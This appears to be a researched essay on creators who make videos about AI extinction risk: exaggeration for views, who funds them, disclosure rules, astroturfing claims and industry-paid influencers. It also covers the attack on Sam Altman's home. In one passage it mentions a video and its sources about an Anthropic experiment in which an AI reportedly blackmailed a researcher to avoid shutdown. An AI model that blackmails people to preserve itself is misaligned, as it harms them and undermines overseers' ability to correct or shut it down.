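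The LessWrong commenter suspected that people on the site would have criticised an equally misleading video that argued for a different conclusion, whereas this one had received only praise. Creators can usefully test their own work by asking whether they would accept the same kind of argument for a conclusion they disagreed with. If someone used a chatbot's answer to show that the risk of extinction was only 1 percent, most people who worry about AI would quickly see the flaw.

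### What might reduce exaggeration

Robert Miles argued in 2021 that creators should look for patrons or grants so that they don't have to chase views for advertisers. He also said they should aim to make the best available explanation of a subject, even if that takes longer, according to Podcasts Distilled's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), a summary of an interview with him. Miles's career shows this can work, since he kept getting grants while publishing only a few videos a year.

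But grants protect creators only if funders care about more than views. Singh's pay-by-the-view scheme would have used donated money to reward popularity. A creator at 4,900 views would have earned $100 for another 100 views, a stronger incentive than advertising could offer to make the title more alarming. The creator could also have changed the title after Singh's team checked the video for accuracy.

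Chen and Abramovitch's formula has a similar weakness, although it takes quality into account. Suppose a sensational version of a video gets ten times as many minutes of viewing, and the evaluator halves its fidelity weight because the message comes across badly. The video's score still rises fivefold. The evaluator would have to cut the weight to a tenth to cancel out the extra viewing. Funders could avoid this by making accuracy a condition of the grant. They could ask an outside expert to check a sample of claims and titles, and refuse to renew the grant if too many were wrong.

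Doom Debates depends much more on donors than on advertisers. In February 2026 Shapira said that YouTube ads brought in $400 a month, and that the show would need about 25 times as many views to pay for production that way. But many of his donors presumably give because they share his sense of danger, and some might stop if he decided the risk was small. There is no sign that they have changed his views, which he held long before he had donors, but the show's funding gives him little financial reason to reconsider them.

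Expert review is probably the simplest way to catch mistakes. If a researcher spent five hours checking a script at $100 an hour, the $500 fee would add about 3 percent to the cost of one of Spartz's videos. The reviewer should see the title and thumbnail too, and any later changes to them, because Spartz introduced "murder" only after the video had flopped. Someone who knows the research but doubts the conclusion would be a better choice, since people who agree with a video are more likely to miss its errors.

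Published sources let viewers check some claims themselves. *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown* matches claims to times in the video in the transcript and links to news stories, research papers and Anthropic's technical appendix. Viewers can look up the prompts to check the claim that the researchers gave no hint about blackmail. But the list gives no source for the narrator's claim that the "godfathers of AI" endorsed the results. The clips it lists of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are labelled 2024, before Anthropic published the experiment.

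Few viewers will open such a list, so important corrections need to be easier to find. YouTube doesn't let creators replace a published video and keep its views, but creators can change its title and description and pin a comment below it. After Anthropic published its 2026 findings, a creator could have written a short note about them in a few minutes.

In a debate, someone who disagrees can correct the host immediately. Shapira argues that audiences can't really understand a guest's position until someone has challenged it. The same applies to the host's position, so viewers learn more from a capable opponent than from another interview with someone who agrees. But good debaters can win with weak arguments, and most of the prominent people Shapira invites don't come. Few people who have seen only an alarming title will probably watch a debate that lasts an hour or two.

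Creators can make a subject entertaining without making it more frightening or overstating the evidence. Shapira has a fire burning behind him and a theme song performed by robots, and he dresses up as a character called Logic Cop when he finds a flaw in someone's reasoning. AI in Context made a film about MechaHitler partly because the incident was grim and funny, and used the film to introduce loss of control and the race between AI companies.

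### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 some people in the AI industry accused those who warn about extinction of encouraging violence. On April 10 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), federal officials alleged that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that described a plan to kill Altman and referred to humanity's "impending extinction".

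He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a July hearing, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" needed to look seriously at what they had "helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney also criticised the rhetoric about AI. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that some of the ideas in circulation "do have consequences" (Fortune, 2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose newsletter criticises alarm about AI, read some of the accused man's online messages and concluded that talk of existential risk had gradually radicalised him (NonZero Newsletter).

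Some evidence suggests a connection. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes a post from a Substack account in the attacker's name that warns of human extinction and praises a "warrior" willing to kill for his ideas. The account also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Over about two years, he posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. A moderator warned him after he wrote that it was time to act. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no other involvement with the group.

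If he wrote the posts and carried out the attack, fear of extinction probably shaped what he thought he was doing. But he might have become violent even if he had never heard the warnings. Millions of people have heard them without attacking anyone, and his lawyer's account suggests that illness played a large part. The evidence about him also concerns a book and a campaign group's chat server, so we can learn little from it about the effects of independent creators' videos.

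Others replied that AI executives had given similar warnings. Altman has said that AI could have extreme consequences. Gizmodo argued that executives had used such warnings partly to sell their products and were now telling everyone else to calm down. That is a good reason not to blame only the industry's critics, but if frightening people about AI can contribute to violence, warnings from YouTubers can do so as well as warnings from executives.

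Altman first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile that he called "incendiary", then withdrew the word. His first explanation shows how easily people can name a cause before they know the facts.

Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence as of mid-April. Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres in a year. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and the councillor found a note that read "No data centers". People who oppose data centres often complain about noise and electricity bills, so fear of extinction is not the only source of anger about AI.

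Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of the non-profit Kairos, thought it wrong to blame people who work on AI safety, but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. That seems right. If only one viewer in 50 million reacted violently, no survey would detect the effect, but a warning seen 200 million times might still reach several such people. Creators can't remove that risk entirely while telling the truth about a danger they believe in, but they can reject violence plainly, as Zvi Mowshowitz did in his newsletter *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, and remove threats from their comments and chat groups.

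Creators can also avoid telling viewers that catastrophe is certain and that nothing lawful can stop it. PauseAI argued that people with no peaceful way to express their fears are more likely to act alone. Nobody has tested that claim in this setting, but giving viewers something useful to do, such as writing to a politician, is sensible anyway.

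## Funders' influence and what creators disclose

Creators who live on grants or commissions have to satisfy their funders as well as their audience. Funders rarely need to ask for specific wording, because they can shape what the public hears by choosing whom to support.

### How a payer can affect a video

The best documented way funders influence creators is by choosing which ones to fund. The Future of Life Institute says on the application page for its media programme that AI companies are racing recklessly to build systems they have no way to control, and it asks for people who want to raise awareness of the danger. A creator who thinks the danger is exaggerated probably wouldn't apply.

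Funding like this leaves creators free to say what they think, but it can still change the balance of what viewers see. Suppose ten equally good creators cover AI, five worried about extinction and five sceptical. Each makes three videos a year in their spare time, so each side makes 15. If grants let four of the worried creators work full-time and make twelve videos a year each, their side makes 51 and the sceptics still make 15, even though none of the ten has changed their message.

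Funders also set topics. One of the institute's priorities since September 2026 is the industry's "race-to-replace", a name that is itself a criticism of the industry. The published terms don't forbid a grantee from arguing that people are unlikely to lose control of AI, but few applicants would risk proposing such a video. Other funders want something more specific. Lebedev, who runs the channel SciencePetr, lists $35,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $120,000 from BlueDot Impact for three videos to promote its courses. BlueDot's funding comes to $40,000 a video and determines part of what each one must contain. A funder's influence can also improve a video. Lebedev told potential donors that chasing a bigger audience would make the channel less serious, and that their money would help him resist doing so.

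Script approval gives a funder the most control. ControlAI's chief executive even co-wrote the film that ControlAI commissioned from Rational Animations. Under Singh's pay-by-the-view scheme, every video was to be checked for accuracy before publication. This can catch mistakes, but creators who get paid only after passing the check will find it hard to refuse changes, even those that have little to do with accuracy.

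The effect of hoping for a grant's renewal is much harder to document. No creator is known to have changed a claim about AI risk to keep a grant, but only the creator would know, and some might not notice themselves doing it. The most likely sign would be reluctance to criticise a funder or a company the funder has a stake in. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the main donors to work on AI risk, were also early investors in Anthropic. Political groups backed by Anthropic's rivals say that the rules safety advocates want would favour Anthropic. Anthropic has said that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

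Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the newspaper that helping AI companies is not why safety advocates raise the alarm. But he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them. A grant-funded creator who goes easy on Anthropic might be protecting a grant or might think the company is more careful than its competitors. Someone could test this by comparing how often grant-funded and viewer-funded channels criticise Anthropic.

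### What creators have to disclose

In the United States, the main rules are the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, which the agency revised in 2023. Creators who endorse something must disclose any connection with the seller that might affect how much viewers trust the endorsement, unless viewers would expect the connection. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand. The agency advises influencers to put it in the video itself, not only in the description. The guides explain how the agency applies a law against deceptive business practices. The agency can pursue the advertiser, the creator or both.

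The agency's advertising guides cover messages that promote a product, which can be a service, brand, company or whole industry. If Google pays a creator to praise Gemini, the creator clearly has to disclose the payment. But if a creator spends a $60,000 foundation grant on twelve videos about loss of control and recommends nothing the foundation offers, the videos probably fall outside the guides because they don't promote a product. The case for disclosure would be much stronger if one of the videos urged viewers to take the foundation's course. However, the agency has limited power over non-profits, which supply most of the grants for videos about AI risk.

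Industry groups can benefit from the same gap. A creator paid to argue that regulation would hurt America is promoting a political opinion, which is much less like an ordinary advert than a post praising one chip company.

YouTube separately requires creators to tick a box if a video contains a paid placement, endorsement or sponsorship, and then shows a brief paid-promotion notice at the start. Its definition of sponsorship includes videos that a third party has financed in whole or in part. Read literally, this could include a grant for a particular film, even if the film advertises nothing. A grant that covers a creator's rent for a year fits the definition less easily. The notice also omits who paid and what they could change in the video, which viewers need to know more for a video about AI policy than for one about headphones.

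The Future of Life Institute's grant terms close part of the gap by requiring everyone its accelerator funds to "disclose our support in a manner appropriate for their platform". The requirement applies whether or not a video promotes anything, so it covers Lebedev's $35,000 as well as a commissioned film. But it doesn't specify the wording or placement, so either a spoken acknowledgement or a line at the bottom of a description might satisfy it.

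A creator could improve disclosure in about ten seconds by telling viewers who paid, whether the payer chose the topic and whether it saw the script. Published grant lists are a poor substitute. The Long-Term Future Fund explained its grants to Robert Miles in detail, but only viewers who already knew about the fund would think to look for the explanation.

### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

On September 5, 2026, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about being offered money to warn that AI will kill everyone. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who profits from anxiety about AI, a lobbying firm that would not name its client offered her a large fee. The firm had already written a script, including which papers to cite, and left her little room to change it. She refused, and said that others pay creators to be optimistic about AI and that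 most deals of either kind go undisclosed.

This is a second-hand version of one person's story, from a commentator who is hostile to both sides. It names neither the firm nor its client, so it is hard to confirm or rebut.

The physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) replied in *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* that grants for educational videos are not unusual. Government departments, foundations and companies have long paid for programmes on American public television to teach children about particular subjects. Some YouTubers do the same kind of teaching, but others, including Hossenfelder, have followers who want their independent judgement. The blogger therefore thought that pitching to her was a bad idea, but that the same pitch was "totally reasonable" for other channels.

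The blogger believed the offer came from effective altruists who fund educational videos. That doesn't sound much like a lobbying firm with a secret client, so the two sides may be arguing about different things. A grant that lets a teacher write their own explainer is easier to defend than a finished script from an anonymous payer, even when the channel only teaches.

The comparison with children's television also works best for settled knowledge. Someone who funds a programme about the alphabet isn't taking sides in a dispute. But experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so anyone who explains the subject has to decide how much weight to give each view. A funder can influence that decision without asking the creator to say anything false.

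### SciShow's paid episode

Critics of the SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for knew about the payment. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) objects that the arrangement was very different from an ordinary sponsorship, in which a reviewer might discuss iPads and then try to sell viewers a screen protector. The whole episode was about ControlAI's cause and ended by sending viewers to ControlAI, so the essay concludes that "the video itself is the advertisement".

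That fairly describes a commissioned video that ends with the sponsor's appeal, and it is a good reason for a label that viewers can't miss.

The essay's other complaints vary in merit. Hank Green read out a one-sentence statement on AI risk that many researchers and executives had signed, but left out the word "extinction". The writer suspected that he wanted viewers worried enough to click, but not so alarmed that they asked awkward questions. Whatever his reason, the omission made the statement vaguer than the one they had signed. The essay also disputes Green's remark that Nobel Prize winners had signed it, but Green was right. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis signed in 2023 and won Nobel Prizes the following year.

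After ControlAI approached Carl Brown, who runs the channel Internet of Bugs, about working together, he looked into it and felt the group was acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry. But ControlAI's web page *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, which the leading companies are trying to build. The essay makes a stronger version of the argument, claiming that ControlAI is lobbying for licences, which large companies could obtain more easily than people who release AI models for anyone to use. That could be true even if no AI company had ever given ControlAI money, and the essay offers no evidence that one has.

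Green answered that he offers viewers a variety of views, including in his unsponsored interviews. "I take all of these points of view seriously," he wrote. He still doubts that AI would kill everyone, which is good evidence that ControlAI did not buy his opinion. But that doesn't settle whether a science channel should let an advocacy group pay for an episode about the group's own cause, especially when the presenter doesn't share its main fear.

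### Are the creator programmes astroturfing?

Astroturfing means making an organised, paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Transformer reported that when applications opened for Plz Don't Kill Us, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described the movement's inner circle as "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". A couple of weeks earlier, his firm, a16z, had finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators in San Francisco.

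Most of the fellows and organisers shrugged off the accusation. One fellow, Camden, agreed that the camp fit "the technical definition". Another, Wyn, argued that artists have always needed resources and succeed because audiences connect with them, whoever paid at the start.

Wyn's reply works well for music, but people who watch a warning about extinction may also want to know how the presenter came to believe it. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, said he would encourage any fellow who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and saw none that made that argument. Many were not about AI, so far fewer could have taken either side. Still, the fellows had varied political views and were not obliged to agree with their hosts, and at least one sceptical video would have been reassuring.

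The organisers did not need to approve scripts to get this result. People who found the idea absurd were less likely to apply, and those who came spent a month among people who took it seriously. Fernandez worried that fellows who thought he or Aella was cool would have a reason to agree with them. Another organiser, keltan, who works at MIRI, valued connections with creators whom the camp had helped to become well known: "If we ever need to call on them, then we can." If a former fellow with a million followers answers such a call, the followers may think it was a spontaneous change of heart unless the fellow mentions the camp.

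Transformer's publisher also runs the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists and pays for them to work in newsrooms.

Protect What's Human, a Future of Life Institute campaign, comes closer to what most people mean by astroturfing. The institute launched it in February 2026 with up to $8 million, much of it for advertising in five US states, according to Huxiu. A public relations firm, People First, recruits creators for the campaign. It looks for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, who don't need a large following. The creators draft, revise and publish posts within a common framework, and the firm pays them 10 to 15 working days later.

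The campaign chooses people such as construction workers because they look like the ordinary public. A paid worker may sincerely fear losing work to AI, but unlabelled posts would mislead viewers about how many people had spoken up unprompted. It is unclear whether the campaign requires its creators to follow the same disclosure rule as the institute's grantees.

### How much of the money reaches creators

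People who make the accusation often point to how much money is behind the movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm, has spent years tracing that money. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Sacks cited her finding that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk. In her October 2026 funding map, she put the figure at about $2.9 billion.

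Very little of this money can have gone to creators. Rational Animations has received about $4.4 million in grants, and Miles's four grants come to about $300,000. A full year of the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would cost $1.2 million, and the creator programme that was probably the Berkeley camp had raised about $480,000. These sums add up to roughly $6.4 million, or 0.2 percent of the $2.9 billion. If the true total for creators were ten times as large, it would be only about 2 percent. Most of the groups Weiss-Blatt has documented are think tanks and other non-profits, which spend money on things such as research, salaries and lobbying.

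That spending can still affect what creators say. A video maker with no grant may rely on a paper from one of these groups, talk to its researchers and repeat its conclusions. The donors have then influenced the video without paying for it, and no disclosure rule applies. Viewers can at least judge the paper's evidence for themselves, unlike a private conversation between a creator and a funder.

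Other totals are even less useful for judging creators. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a Bull Moose Project report, which found that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy called the article deceptive. Coefficient Giving also gives large sums to global health and animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of its spending on AI. The Bull Moose Project counted $611 million in donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

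### Influencers who promote the industry's side

The same New York Post article quotes Nathan Leamer complaining about a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer runs Build American AI, which pays influencers to argue the opposite. According to Huxiu, WIRED reported that the group offered TikTok creators $5,000 a video. The creators worked from scripts warning that America would lose the technology race if it regulated AI for safety, and they got their money within days of posting. The $5,000 fee is more than twelve times the top rate in Singh's scheme, and at that price the Future of Life Institute's planned $100,000 a month would buy only 20 videos.

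Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can raise unlimited donations), funds Build American AI. It has claimed more than $140 million in donations and pledges, and had $51 million in cash in April 2026. Its backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI has said that the company itself has no organisational link to the super PAC and has given it no money. As with Weiss-Blatt's map, the total is a poor guide to what creators receive, since super PACs exist mainly to influence elections.

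In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described a larger and less open operation. Its reporter, Philip Dowdell, found that many links in posts on X passed through a tracking address before reaching an article. He traced the address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators when their followers click or take some other action. More than 80 influencers had used such links over more than a year to promote articles about AI. Many of the articles defended chip sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Most of the posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them, but one carried an advertising label and named Build American AI.

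The tracking links are good evidence of a connection to Urban Legend, and one frequent user of the links openly invited followers to sign up as paid influencers. The links are weaker evidence of who hired the firm, because an article that helps Nvidia may come from Nvidia, a political ally or an investor. Model Republic described the payments only as likely, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

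The table compares the main arrangements on both sides.

| Arrangement | Payment | Control over the words | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's accelerator | Grants from a planned $100,000 a month | Creator writes, with priority topics | Required by the grant terms |
| ControlAI's film with Rational Animations | Not published | Written jointly | Narrator thanks ControlAI |
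| Protect What's Human | A fee for each post | Creator drafts within a common framework | Unclear |
| Build American AI's TikTok videos | $5,000 a video | Payer supplies a script | Unclear |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | A fee for each click or action | Payer chooses the article to promote | Mostly none |

On this evidence, the safety side has the better record on disclosure, mainly because of the accelerator's rule and ControlAI's open sponsorship. The two sides differ less in how much they control what creators say. Build American AI's scripts leave a creator much less freedom than an accelerator grant does, but ControlAI helped write the film it paid for, and Hossenfelder's story suggests that someone on the safety side has also offered a finished script.

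The investigators also take a side in this debate, since Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies. In an earlier article there, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) examined more than 10,000 posts and found that accounts with ties to the industry had helped drive the attacks on safety advocates after Jacob Coxon's resignation. He had chosen accounts that were already making those attacks, so his sample can't show how much of the wider criticism came from the industry. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry. Johnston also acknowledged that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and deserve scepticism as well.

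Nobody appears to have searched as thoroughly for hidden payments to people who warn about AI. Three of the articles in Urban Legend's campaigns took a cautious view of AI, so some unlabelled posts probably did too. Dowdell's method would also miss most undisclosed grants, because a creator funded for a year doesn't need to put a tracking link in a post.
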